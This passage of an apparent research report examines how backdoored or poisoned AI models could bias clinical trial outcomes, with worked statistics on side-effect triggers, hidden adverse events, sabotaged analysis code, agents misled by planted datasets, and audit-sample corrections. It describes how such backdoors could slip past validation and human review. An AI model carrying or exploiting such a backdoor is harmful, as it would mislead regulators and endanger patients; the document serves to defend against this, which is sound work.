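D(observed) is the average gap in points between a reading and the reference, and D(chance) is the average gap expected if the two were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

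| Feature | Pathologist alone | AIM-NASH alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

Pathologists who used the tool did clearly better on inflammation and ballooning and about as well on fat and fibrosis. The tool gave identical scores when PathAI ran it five times on the same images. There is also some evidence that the scores relate to patient outcomes. In *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, a 2024 paper on the tool's development, a finer-grained version of the scores predicted how long patients with advanced fibrosis would go without their disease getting worse.

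However, the last two columns are almost the same. The tool often differed from the expert panel, and a pathologist's review did little to bring its scores closer to the panel's. The review rules may be one reason. The pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks for signs of other diseases, and accepts or rejects each score. But under the procedure the EMA assessed, a pathologist who differs from the tool by only one point accepts its score. If they differ by two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

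In the validation, scores differed by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%. Yet one of the main endpoints in MASH trials is an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage, so a tampered version of the tool could change whether a patient counted as improved without triggering a second review.

The FDA (2025) describes pathologists as fully responsible for the final interpretation. That responsibility protects a trial only if they are willing and allowed to overrule the AIM-NASH tool. A trial may also have fewer pathologists, because one using the tool can replace the usual consensus of three, according to the EMA's announcement.

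PathAI also applied the tool to finished trials, this time with no pathologist reviewing its scores. In FALCON 1, a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the original readings had shown some benefit but no statistically significant difference from placebo. With AIM-NASH's readings the difference was significant, which shows that a trial's conclusion can depend on who or what reads the biopsies. In two trials of another drug, resmetirom, both the original readings and the tool's showed a significant benefit. The EMA saw no sign of systematic bias, since the tool made some results look stronger and others weaker.

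AIM-NASH has much better provenance than the model in the heart trial. PathAI trained from scratch the models that label liver tissue, although the one that detects flaws in the slides started from an earlier model. PathAI gives each set of weights a unique identifier and has frozen the software versions, so it can confirm that the same slide still gets the same score. The EMA's qualification covers only this locked version, and a drug company has to report any later changes when it applies for approval. PathAI also plans to track how often pathologists disagree with the tool, which might reveal tampering that changed the scores enough.

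The validation results described here would not rule out a backdoor, because the slides came from earlier trials. If a new drug left a distinctive mark in liver tissue, that mark could serve as a trigger. This limit applies to accuracy testing in general and is no reason to suspect AIM-NASH.

### Elsa and other regulators' tools

Regulators use AI to read what companies send them. In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, a language-model assistant that helps its staff summarise documents, analyse data and review clinical trials. By December 2025, the FDA was reporting that more than 70% of staff used it voluntarily. Nathan Brown, a lawyer who advises drug companies, said he did not know exactly what that figure meant, since it could include people who use Elsa only for minor tasks.

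That month the FDA also gave all staff access to AI agents. Their planned uses include reviewing products before approval and supporting inspections. The FDA reported 148% more AI uses in 2025 than in 2024 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The agency's chief AI officer and the commissioner who introduced Elsa have since left, but the acting commissioner has said that AI remains a priority.

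Elsa does not change a company's trial data, but a poor summary could lead a reviewer to miss a problem. The law firm Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) gives the example of an AI tool that reports 100 papers finding a substance dangerous and three finding it safe, without considering which studies were better. Answers to the same question can also vary. Brown has seen FDA feedback that made so little sense that he doubted the reviewer had written it, but that does not show that Elsa wrote it.

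European regulators have used AI mainly for search and office work. The EMA's Scientific Explorer finds earlier regulatory documents, and since March 2026 it has covered applications for new human medicines, according to the EMA's *Artificial intelligence*. The tools that Sweden's medicines agency shares with other European regulators include one that answers regulatory questions.

### Why a sponsor might choose an open-weight model

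The main attraction of open-weight models is privacy, since patients' records can stay in house. This may make it easier to comply with privacy law and keep the promises made to patients when they joined the trial.

The user can also freeze the model's version. A trial may last for years, and if the model changed halfway through, the sponsor might be unable to tell whether a shift in the results came from the patients or the model. This matters to regulators, and the EMA insisted on a locked version of AIM-NASH. A language model's output is often partly random even when its weights are frozen, so the user also has to fix the sampling settings and the surrounding software.

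These benefits are also possible without open weights. AIM-NASH runs on PathAI's online platform, and PathAI keeps the version fixed for its customers. A closed-model company could offer a similar arrangement by contract.

National rules may also influence the choice of model. Anthony Schiavone, a lawyer at the laboratory equipment company Agilent, said in December 2025 that some countries do not allow models such as ChatGPT and favour domestic ones such as DeepSeek's, which are open-weight. A company running a trial in several countries might need different models in different places, and would have to show that the models assessed patients the same way.

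In return, the sponsor takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do. PathAI validated AIM-NASH, monitors it and documents changes. Nobody else has to do this for a model that the sponsor downloads from a stranger, so the sponsor has to establish the model's provenance, test it on the right kind of records, protect the files and keep a copy. If a contract research organisation chose the model, the sponsor may not know which one it is using, but is still responsible for the trial.

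These are reasons to use open-weight models, but they do not show how many trials use them. Nearly all the tools' names on the EMA's list are confidential, so an outsider can't tell which of the tools, if any, are open-weight. Schiavone's example was about national restrictions in general and did not mention a trial.

### Reports of corrupted trials

The EMA's report doesn't mention any trial result corrupted by a poisoned model, and Abtahi and colleagues reported no actual attacks on health care AI. The heart trial is therefore hypothetical. It combines attacks that researchers have carried out in laboratories with tasks that companies have discussed with regulators.

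This is weak evidence that no such case has occurred. The EMA set out to list uses of AI and was not looking for sabotage. A sponsor might also mistake a backdoor's effects for ordinary errors or a real drug effect, and would then have no reason to report them as an attack.

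## How a corrupted model can change a trial's result

A model used to judge whether a treatment worked will misclassify some patients even if nobody has tampered with it. The harm depends on the number of errors and, even more, on whether they are equally common in both arms of the trial.

### Errors that are equal in both arms

Suppose the endpoint is whether a patient responds to treatment. The model's sensitivity, Se, is the share of true responders that it records as responders. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of non-responders that it records as non-responders. If the true response rate is p, then

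observed rate = p · Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

The first term covers the responders the model finds, and the second covers the non-responders it wrongly counts as responders. Let p₁ be the true rate in the treated arm and p₂ the true rate in the control arm. If Se and Sp are the same in both arms, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1)(p₁ − p₂).

For an imperfect model that does better than guessing, Se + Sp − 1 lies between 0 and 1, so a real effect looks smaller than it is. If the drug does nothing, p₁ − p₂ is zero and the model's errors cancel out, leaving only chance differences between the arms.

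The table applies this to an invented trial with 400 patients per arm, in which 45% of patients on the drug and 30% of those on a placebo truly respond. Power is the chance that the trial finds a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed, treated arm | Observed, control arm | Difference | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 15.0 points | 99% |
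| 0.90 | 0.95 | 43.3% | 30.5% | 12.8 points | 96% |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 42.5% | 35.0% | 7.5 points | 59% |

A fairly good model only slightly raises the chance that a useful drug fails this trial, while the poor one raises it to two in five. Someone who wanted a competitor's drug to fail could therefore make the model less accurate. But a test on a few hundred ordinary cases would show that the model in the last row is right about only three patients in four.

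Lee, Kross and colleagues did this calculation for a real trial with 2,512 patients in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* (2023). The trial tested whether prompting hospital doctors led to more conversations with seriously ill patients about the goals of their care. The researchers fine-tuned Bio+ClinicalBERT, a small language model that anyone can download, to find records of these conversations, then compared its answers with people's readings of 159 patients' records. At one setting, the model had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 89.2%. Its errors raised the smallest difference the trial could detect with 80% power from 5.4 to 7.6 percentage points, close to the formula's result (5.4 / 0.717 = 7.5).

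The researchers decided to have people read only the passages that the model scored highly, 0.8% of the total. This removes false positives, but a backdoor that lowered the scores could still hide conversations, because nobody would read those passages. The calculation also assumed equal errors in both arms, but doctors in one arm had received suggested wording for the conversation. If they copied it into their notes, the model's error rate might have differed between the arms.

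Equal errors can still mislead in a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. The errors shrink the observed difference between the drugs, which helps the new drug pass. Suppose 45% of patients respond to the established drug and 30% to the new one, and the new drug passes if the 95% confidence interval rules out a shortfall of 10 points or more. With 400 patients per arm and perfect records, it would pass less than 0.1% of the time. With the poor model from the table, it would pass about 11% of the time. *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, which simulated vaccine trials, also found that imperfect tests for infection could make a finding of non-inferiority much more likely.

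When a trial uses a composite endpoint, which counts any of several events, a model can reverse the result even if it misses the same share of each type of event in both arms. Suppose 10% of treated patients die and another 20% go into hospital, compared with 20% and 5% in the control arm. The true totals are 30% and 25%. If a model records every death but misses half the admissions in each arm, the totals become 20% and 22.5%, and the treated arm looks better because admissions made up more of its total. *Bias despite masked assessment of clinical outcomes* gives an example in which errors of this kind make a treatment that lowers a risk appear to raise it.

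### A backdoor that favours one arm

Now suppose the drug is useless and 30% of patients respond in both arms. The model normally has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so it would record 30.5% as responders in each arm. It also has a backdoor that marks every affected patient as a responder. The trigger is a side effect that appears in the notes of 20% of treated patients and 2% of control patients. If these patients respond at the same true rate as everyone else, the observed rates are

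treated arm: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.305 = 0.444

control arm: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.305 = 0.319.

The difference is 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of 3.4 points, which gives a z value of about 3.7, well above the 1.96 needed for significance. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 4,000 trials. The false result of 44.4% against 31.9% also closely resembles the 43.3% against 30.5% that the same model, without the backdoor, would report for the drug that really works.

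On notes without the trigger, the model is right 93.5% of the time. In this trial it would judge 92% of control patients and 81% of treated patients correctly, but the sponsor would see this difference only by checking the model against human judgement separately in each arm.

The backdoor in the heart trial hides admissions instead of inventing responders, which has less effect when most patients have no admission to hide. If 30% of patients in both arms were admitted for heart failure, the same trigger rates would give observed rates of 24.4% in the drug arm and 29.9% in the control arm. The chance of a significant result in the drug's favour would be about 42% with 400 patients per arm and about 97% with 2,000. A larger trial reduces random error but not this bias, so it makes the false result more convincing.

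The backdoor can change the result even if it often fails. Some of the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted worked on about half of attempts. In the useless-drug example, a backdoor that worked on half of the affected patients would give observed rates of about 37.5% and 31.2%. The trial would then have a 46% chance of a significant result in the drug's favor, compared with 2.5% with an uncorrupted model.

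If the two arms start out equal, the backdoor has to change about 27 outcomes in the treated arm to make the difference significant. When a trial is close to the threshold, changing a few patients' outcomes can change whether its result is significant. Researchers measure this with the fragility index, the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a significant result to stop being significant. In *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19*, the median index was 4 across 47 trials and 2.5 across the drug treatment trials among them. *The fragility index*, a study of 123 trials in head and neck cancer, found a median of 2.

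The dispute over Tavneos, a drug for a rare disease that inflames blood vessels, did not involve AI, but it shows how much a few outcomes can matter. According to the FDA, the first analysis of the main trial did not support the conclusion that the drug worked, and staff who knew which patients were taking it then manipulated the results. MedPage Today's *FDA vs. Amgen* (2026) reports that they selected nine of the 331 patients to have their outcomes judged again. Five patients on the drug were changed from "not in sustained remission" to "sustained remission", which made the drug's advantage statistically significant. RheumNow gives the remission rates as 65.7% on the drug and 54.9% in the control arm. Amgen (2026), which bought the drug's developer in 2022, argues that the second judgement followed the protocol. A backdoor in a model that judges outcomes could change five of them even if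 no one at the company knew which patients had received the drug.

### What blinding and randomisation still protect

If a trigger is unrelated to treatment, randomisation will spread the affected patients about equally across the arms. Suppose the side effect in the last example appeared in 11% of patients in each arm. The model would record about 38% as responders in both, and the useless drug would still show no benefit. A real effect would shrink by a further 11%, which is harmful but much less serious than a false success.

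Blinding the doctors helps because it makes the notes from the two arms more alike. A model that reads those notes is blinded only if nothing in them indicates the treatment. Hiding the column that lists each patient's arm is necessary but not enough, because a clue in the text can change the model's output even if the model doesn't identify the treatment from it.

Even without an attacker, errors can differ between trial arms because the treatment makes the outcome easier or harder to detect, as *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) points out. A backdoor triggered by a side effect works in the same way, except that someone has deliberately created the link between treatment and error.

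Side effects are the most obvious weak point because a drug causes them after randomisation. An attacker may be able to guess them from earlier trials or similar drugs, and needs no access to the treatment codes. Side effects can also change the records indirectly, because patients who feel unwell have more appointments and blood tests. Their files therefore contain more text, with more chances for a trigger to appear.

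A hospital's name or writing style is usually less useful as a trigger. Many trials randomise patients separately within each hospital, so each hospital contributes similar numbers of patients to both arms. Cluster trials lack this protection because they assign whole hospitals to one treatment or the other. Every note from a hospital then belongs to the same arm, so a feature of its records can identify the treatment perfectly.

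A backdoor that responds to dates can bias a trial's result when the proportion of patients assigned to each arm changes over time. Suppose a trial assigns its first 400 patients equally, then assigns 300 of the next 400 to the drug. The later period accounts for 60% of treated patients but only 33% of control patients, so a backdoor that responded to later dates would affect the treated arm more. Comparing patients only with others from the same period would largely remove this bias. It would not remove bias from a backdoor that responded to a side effect, because the frequency of the side effect differs between the arms throughout the trial.

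A model's predictions have to be independent of which patients received the drug, even when the model reads only information collected before treatment. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) raises the concern that a model used to reanalyse an old trial may have seen the trial's results during training, which could make its predictions depend on who received the drug. This can't happen with a new trial whose results nobody has published.

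### Missed adverse events

A corrupted model can also make a drug look safer than it is. Suppose a serious liver reaction occurs in 40 of 1,000 treated patients and 20 of 1,000 control patients. If the model misses half the reactions in both arms, it records 20 and 10. The recorded risk is still twice as high in the treated arm. Martin explains in *Example of Misclassification Bias* that the ratio holds when the only errors are missed events and the same share is missed in both arms. But z falls from 2.6 to 1.8, below the usual threshold for significance.

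If a backdoor hides 20 of the 40 reactions in the treated arm and none in the control arm, the model records 20 in each arm and the risk disappears from the results. The model's overall accuracy is still 99%, with 20 errors among 2,000 patients. A high accuracy figure is close to meaningless for rare events, since a model that never recorded a reaction would be right about 97% of these patients.

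Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a similar problem in an antibiotic study of 10,000 patients. The drug's true effect was to multiply the odds of an adverse event by about 2.7 (a log odds ratio of 1.0). They compared three hypothetical models.

| Errors | Overall accuracy | Estimated effect | Approximate odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 15% of all patients | 85.0% | 0.62 | 1.9 |
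| Misses 25% of events in the treated arm, 1% in the control arm | 93.6% | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of events in the treated arm, 30% in the control arm | 93.8% | 1.43 | 4.2 |

The least accurate model gave the estimate closest to the truth. The other two had nearly the same accuracy, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other much more dangerous. Yang and Wang chose these error rates to illustrate the problem, so the simulation does not show how often real models behave this way.

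A sponsor may also be less likely to notice missing safety data than a strange result on the primary endpoint. The sponsor plans the trial's size around that endpoint, but patients can report hundreds of kinds of adverse event. Most are too rare for one trial to measure reliably, so a low count looks like chance or a sign that the drug is safe.

### Altered analysis code

An AI agent that writes statistical programs can change a result even if every patient's record is correct. It could reverse the labels of the arms, merge the wrong files or leave out certain patients. In the earlier example of the useless drug, each arm had 120 true responders among 400 patients. If the program leaves out 80 treated patients who stopped taking the drug early and had not responded, the treated arm's response rate rises from 30% to 37.5% and the difference between the arms becomes significant. The trial's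 plan would normally require counting those patients, but the code that omits them might be a single line among thousands.

An honest mistake of about that size reversed the conclusion of a trial published in 2018 in *JAMA*, a leading medical journal. The trial tested a programme to help people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease manage their illness. An analyst swapped the two arms when changing their codes from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1. According to the *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* (2019), the analyst's test programs did not reveal the mistake because they displayed only a variable called "arm", without the names of the groups. The programme had appeared to reduce hospital admissions and emergency visits. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the corrected analysis found that patients in the programme averaged 1.4 admissions and emergency visits combined over six months,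 compared with 0.7 for those receiving usual care.

In 2024 another of the *JAMA* journals retracted a randomised trial that compared e-cigarettes with other ways to stop smoking. Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted* (2024) quotes the notice, which attributes the retraction to "significant coding errors that are difficult to rectify". Both cases show that such errors can get past a trial's own statisticians and a journal's reviewers, though neither suggests sabotage.

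Language models make similar mistakes without any tampering. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), raters examined code that models wrote in SAS, a statistical programming language. The code sometimes used the wrong variables or datasets, or the wrong options for a statistical model. Some of these errors stop a program from running. Others are more dangerous because the program finishes and produces a plausible number. A poisoned agent could make this second kind of error whenever a certain drug or company name appeared in its files.

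Code is easier to check than a model's judgement of a note, because a statistician can read the program, run it again and find the line that produced the result.

### Distorted literature reviews

Before a trial starts, the sponsor reviews earlier research to choose a dose, a comparator and the number of patients. A false review can lead the sponsor to design the trial badly, even though it can't change the outcomes of a well-run trial. Suppose a review predicts response rates of 45% with the drug and 30% with the comparator. About 214 patients per arm would give the trial 90% power. If the true rates are 38% and 30%, a trial of that size has only a 42% chance of success, and the company may abandon a drug that works.

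In a non-inferiority trial, the sponsor uses past studies of the established drug to decide how much worse the new one may be. A review that exaggerates the established drug's benefit could make too large a shortfall seem acceptable. A poor drug would then pass the trial even though all the trial's own data were correct.

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested whether an outsider could mislead AI agents doing research. They altered copies of real datasets on subjects such as hiring discrimination and self-driving cars, added misleading descriptions, and placed them where the agents would find them among genuine datasets. They did not poison the agents' training data. The copies looked public to the agents but were in private storage, so nobody else could download them.

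Three widely used agents did 450 research runs in total. In 49.56% of the runs, the final write-up included the false findings without a warning, and the agent flagged the manipulation in only 6%. The attack's success rate ranged from 31% for OpenAI's Codex to 62% for Google's Gemini CLI. It worked about equally well whether the altered data exaggerated an effect or made it disappear. Some agents that found both versions criticised the genuine dataset and accepted the false one. Some also called an altered dataset a preregistered study, although its description did not include that claim.

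None of the five subjects was a drug, and a company reviewing evidence for a trial would normally have experts read the main studies. The experiment is more worrying for the early stages of a review, when an agent decides which sources anyone will read. When Gyevnár and colleagues told the agents to check each dataset's provenance, look for statistical oddities and compare it with related data, none of the runs ended with an undetected false conclusion.

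Ordinary errors can distort reviews too. In *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 extracted exactly the right numbers for only 48.7% of outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure. Current models are much more capable, but a wrong number in a review would still look like an ordinary mistake.

### Telling sabotage from ordinary error

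In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often models lead researchers to wrong statistical conclusions when nobody has attacked the models. The name comes from "p-hacking", in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. A researcher who uses a language model to label data can also change the labels, by choosing another model or rewording the instructions.

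The study used 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, the researchers compared two groups of texts, first using human labels and then labels from 18 models with several versions of the instructions. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction. The table gives the results for the best and worst models.

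| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| False difference, where human labels showed none | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Missed difference, where human labels showed one | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Reversed difference, where human labels showed one | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31.2% | 50.3% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and those where they do not. On one task, even models that labelled accurately, with an F1 score of 93% (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%.

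If the models' errors had been equally common in both groups, the rate of false differences should have been around 5%. A rate of 26% suggests that error rates often differed between groups even without an attacker. But this figure probably overstates the risk in a blinded trial. About half the hypotheses compared texts that contained a certain word with texts that did not, so the difference between the groups was visible in the model's input. Notes from the two arms of a blinded trial should be much more alike. The models are also old now, and the human labels gave only an estimate of the truth.

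Yang and Wang's reanalysis of a randomised education trial is closer to the medical case. Eight models marked essays by children who had or had not received special reading lessons. The marks from all eight showed that the lessons helped, but the estimated effect was smaller, at 0.19 to 0.35, than the 0.44 from human markers. The model whose marks agreed best with the human markers' did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

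Baumann and colleagues also found that, by picking among the models and instructions tested in their study, a dishonest researcher could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had none and hide a real one for 98.1% of the others. They describe such manipulation as "virtually undetectable post hoc". A sponsor who had seen the unblinded results would therefore not need a poisoned model. Committing to a model and its instructions before anyone sees the results prevents this selection, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor that was already in the model when the sponsor chose it.

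A wrong result is very weak evidence of sabotage because ordinary errors are so common. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor that always produces a wrong conclusion, while the other models produce one 31% of the time. Only about one in 300 of the models that gave a wrong conclusion would have a backdoor. Disagreement between two models wouldn't prove much either. Yang and Wang found that even leading models with similar scores gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions in two standard tests.

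The pattern of errors is more informative, especially if adding a side effect to a note reliably changes the model's answer for no medical reason. But even a regular pattern does not prove intent, as with DeepSeek-R1's flawed code for Tibet. People who review whole research projects have the same problem. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors did not distinguish sabotaged from honest work significantly better than chance.

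Stronger evidence has to come from outside the trial data. Investigators could compare the model's files with the developer's original, or find poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data. An unexplained edit that produces the errors would be hard to dismiss as chance. If the firm has deleted the model or never recorded where it came from, investigators may be able to show that the trial's result is wrong but never learn whether someone caused the error deliberately.

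## Checks in the trial that limit the damage

A sponsor can protect a trial's result without knowing whether its model has a backdoor, but it needs to know how often the model is wrong in each arm of the trial. People can measure this without knowing the trigger by using an audit sample, a randomly chosen set of cases that they read independently of the model. If a side effect sets off the backdoor in one in five treated patients, it will do so in about one in five of the treated patients in the sample.

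### Correcting the result with an audit sample

Suppose a model reads the notes of all N patients in one arm and people read a random n of them. Let Ŷ be the model's reading (1 for a responder, 0 for a non-responder) and Y the human reading. The corrected response rate is

corrected rate = (average of Ŷ over all N patients) + (average of Y − Ŷ over the n audited patients).

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues call the second part the rectifier in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). If the model counts too many responders, the rectifier is negative and lowers the rate. A worse model makes the corrected rate less precise, but however bad the model is, the corrected rate averaged over all possible random samples equals the rate people would have found by reading every note.

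The survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published this formula in 1976 as the difference estimator, long before it got its current name. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that PPI and the difference estimator are identical. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge the connection and extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

In the last section's example, the drug was useless, and 30% of the 400 patients in each arm responded. Because of the backdoor, the model recorded 44.4% of patients on the drug as responders, compared with 31.9% in the control arm. Suppose people then read the notes of 100 randomly chosen patients in each arm. On average, they will disagree with the model about 19 of the treated patients, 17 of whom are non-responders that the model counted as responders. In the control arm, they will disagree about 8,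 including 5 non-responders counted as responders. The average corrections are −14.4 and −1.9 percentage points, which bring both arms back to 30%, though the corrections from any single audit will be off by some amount.

Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, derive the size of that error for randomised trials. With a simple random sample in each arm, the variance of the corrected difference is approximately the sum over both arms of

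(1 − n/N) · V(Y − Ŷ)/n + V(Y)/N,

where V is the variance of the quantity in brackets. The second term would remain even if people read every note, and the first is the price of reading only some. In the example V(Y − Ŷ) is 0.171 in the treated arm and 0.077 in the control arm, and V(Y) is 0.21 in both. The total is 0.0029, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.11, or 11 percentage points. The table compares this with other choices.

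| Notes that people read | Use of the model | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 per arm | None | ±0.06 |
| 200 per arm | Backdoored model, corrected | ±0.08 |
| 100 per arm | Same model without the backdoor, corrected | ±0.09 |
| 100 per arm | Backdoored model, corrected | ±0.11 |
| 100 per arm | None | ±0.13 |

Even the backdoored model adds a little information, because its predictions are correct for most patients. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes a later version of the method that automatically gives a less reliable model less weight. Here the best weights would be about 0.58 in the treated arm and 0.81 in the control arm, and the interval would shrink to about ±0.10.

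The audit also reduces the trial's power when nobody has tampered with the model. If the drug really raised the response rate from 30% to 45%, the trial would have 96% power with the uncorrected model and about 90% after the correction. Using only the human readings of the same 200 patients would give about 60%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software that a sponsor can use to work out beforehand how many readings it needs.

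The statistician has to calculate a separate correction for each arm. If they average the errors from both arms and apply a single correction to everyone, it cancels out when they compare the arms. The false difference of 12.5 points remains, and Mozer shows that extra readings will not reduce it.

The disagreement rates of 19% and 8% suggest that the model treats the arms differently. But with 100 readings per arm, a gap that size would be significant in a standard test only about two times in three, so an audit that finds no significant difference doesn't prove to a sponsor that the model hasn't been poisoned.

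### What the audit depends on

The audited patients have to be a random sample from the trial itself, so the firm in the heart trial could not use its 400 notes from an older trial or whichever notes hospitals sent in first.

The selection also must not influence the model or be known to whoever runs it. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) traces the bias in this kind of estimate to predictions that depend on which cases were sampled. If the firm fine-tuned its model on the audited notes, the model would make fewer errors on those notes than on the rest, and the correction would be too small. An insider could deliberately cause the same problem by fixing only the audited answers. The simplest protection is to run the model on every patient, store the answers where nobody can edit them, and only then draw the sample.

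Nobody has to break the blind to draw the sample. A random 200 of the 800 patients will include about 100 from each arm, and the statistician can calculate a separate correction for each arm after unblinding.

Finally, the method treats the human reading as correct. Readers who see the side effect in a note may guess which treatment the patient received and judge the patient more favourably, and the audit would then adjust the model towards their bias. Having two people read each note independently would reveal careless mistakes but not a bias they share.

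Checking a random sample has precedent in drug trials. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) proposed verifying a sample of records instead of typing all of them in twice. Applying the correction to outcomes read by a model is newer, and much of the work comes from education. Mozer and colleagues used it with ChatGPT's scores in an education trial. *Prediction-powered Inference for Clinical Trials* (Poulet, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses the method differently, to predict from patients' initial data how they would have fared without treatment.

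### Reviewers who defer to the model

An audit reader must not see the model's answer. If the readers in the example saw it and accepted half of its errors, the disagreement rates would fall to about 10% and 4%, and a false difference of about 6 points would remain after the correction.

Accepting half is a plausible guess. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and was wrong more often than a product on sale should be, so the exact figures may not apply in hospitals.

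Pathologists in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* were right about 76% of difficult liver cancer cases without help, but only 31% of those on which the model was wrong. The cases the model got wrong may also have been harder for people, which would explain part of that drop. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with planted errors, avoids this problem. In it, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Those whose recommendations contained errors in three cases scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

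The effect is not always this large. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong advice lowered accuracy in reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign of copying in a real-world trial. Its researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment, and did hardly better than chance. This is reassuring about ordinary consultations, but the chatbot had no planted errors, so the trial did not test whether doctors would catch them.

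These results matter most where the only safeguard is a person reviewing the model's answers. Pathologists who read the same slides agreed almost perfectly when they used AIM-NASH, the liver biopsy tool, with kappas of 0.91 to 1, compared with −0.05 to 0.73 without it, according to the EMA. The tool is meant to make scores consistent, but if everyone accepts its scores, agreement between pathologists doesn't show whether the scores are right, and a second assisted reader adds little protection.

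Warnings about a model's reliability can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in half the cases. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). A sponsor could also plant a few wrong answers in a practice run and count how many the reviewers catch.

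### Rare events

A small audit works for a common outcome such as response to treatment, but fails for rare ones. In the earlier safety example, 40 of 1,000 treated patients and 20 of 1,000 control patients had a serious liver reaction, and a backdoor hid half of the reactions in the treated arm. An audit of 100 treated patients would find two hidden reactions on average, and about 12% of the time it would find none. Each hidden reaction found would count as ten in the corrected total, so the corrected difference between the arms would have a 95% interval of about ±3 percentage points, which is more than the true difference of 2 points.

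An audit is most dangerous when it finds no errors, because the correction and the estimated variance of the model's errors are then both zero. The simple formula would give a difference of zero between the arms, plus or minus 1.2 points, and that interval excludes the true difference. The formula relies on large-sample theory, which breaks down when the sample contains hardly any errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give methods that avoid this assumption, but their intervals are wider. An audit of 100 patients that finds no missed reaction is still compatible, by the rule for tests without failures, with a model that misses a reaction in about 3% of patients, or 30 in an arm of 1,000.

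It is better to have people read more of the notes where errors are likely. Suppose 100 patients in each arm have an abnormal liver test. People can read all of those patients' notes to find every reaction that showed up in the blood, then read a smaller random sample of the rest to check for reactions that did not. The statistician then weights each group by its share of the arm. Mozer and colleagues prove that the estimate stays unbiased even if the groups depend on what happened after treatment or on the model's own answers, provided nobody uses the human readings to form the groups. But if no blood test or other record indicates who might have had the event, people may have to read nearly all the notes.

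### A second model

A second model can read every patient for little more than the cost of computing. Suppose the sponsor adds one that is as accurate as the first but has no backdoor, and that the two models' errors are independent apart from those the backdoor causes. Their readings would differ for 24% of treated patients and 13% of control patients. With 400 patients per arm, a standard test would find this difference between the arms significant about 97% of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time for the audit.

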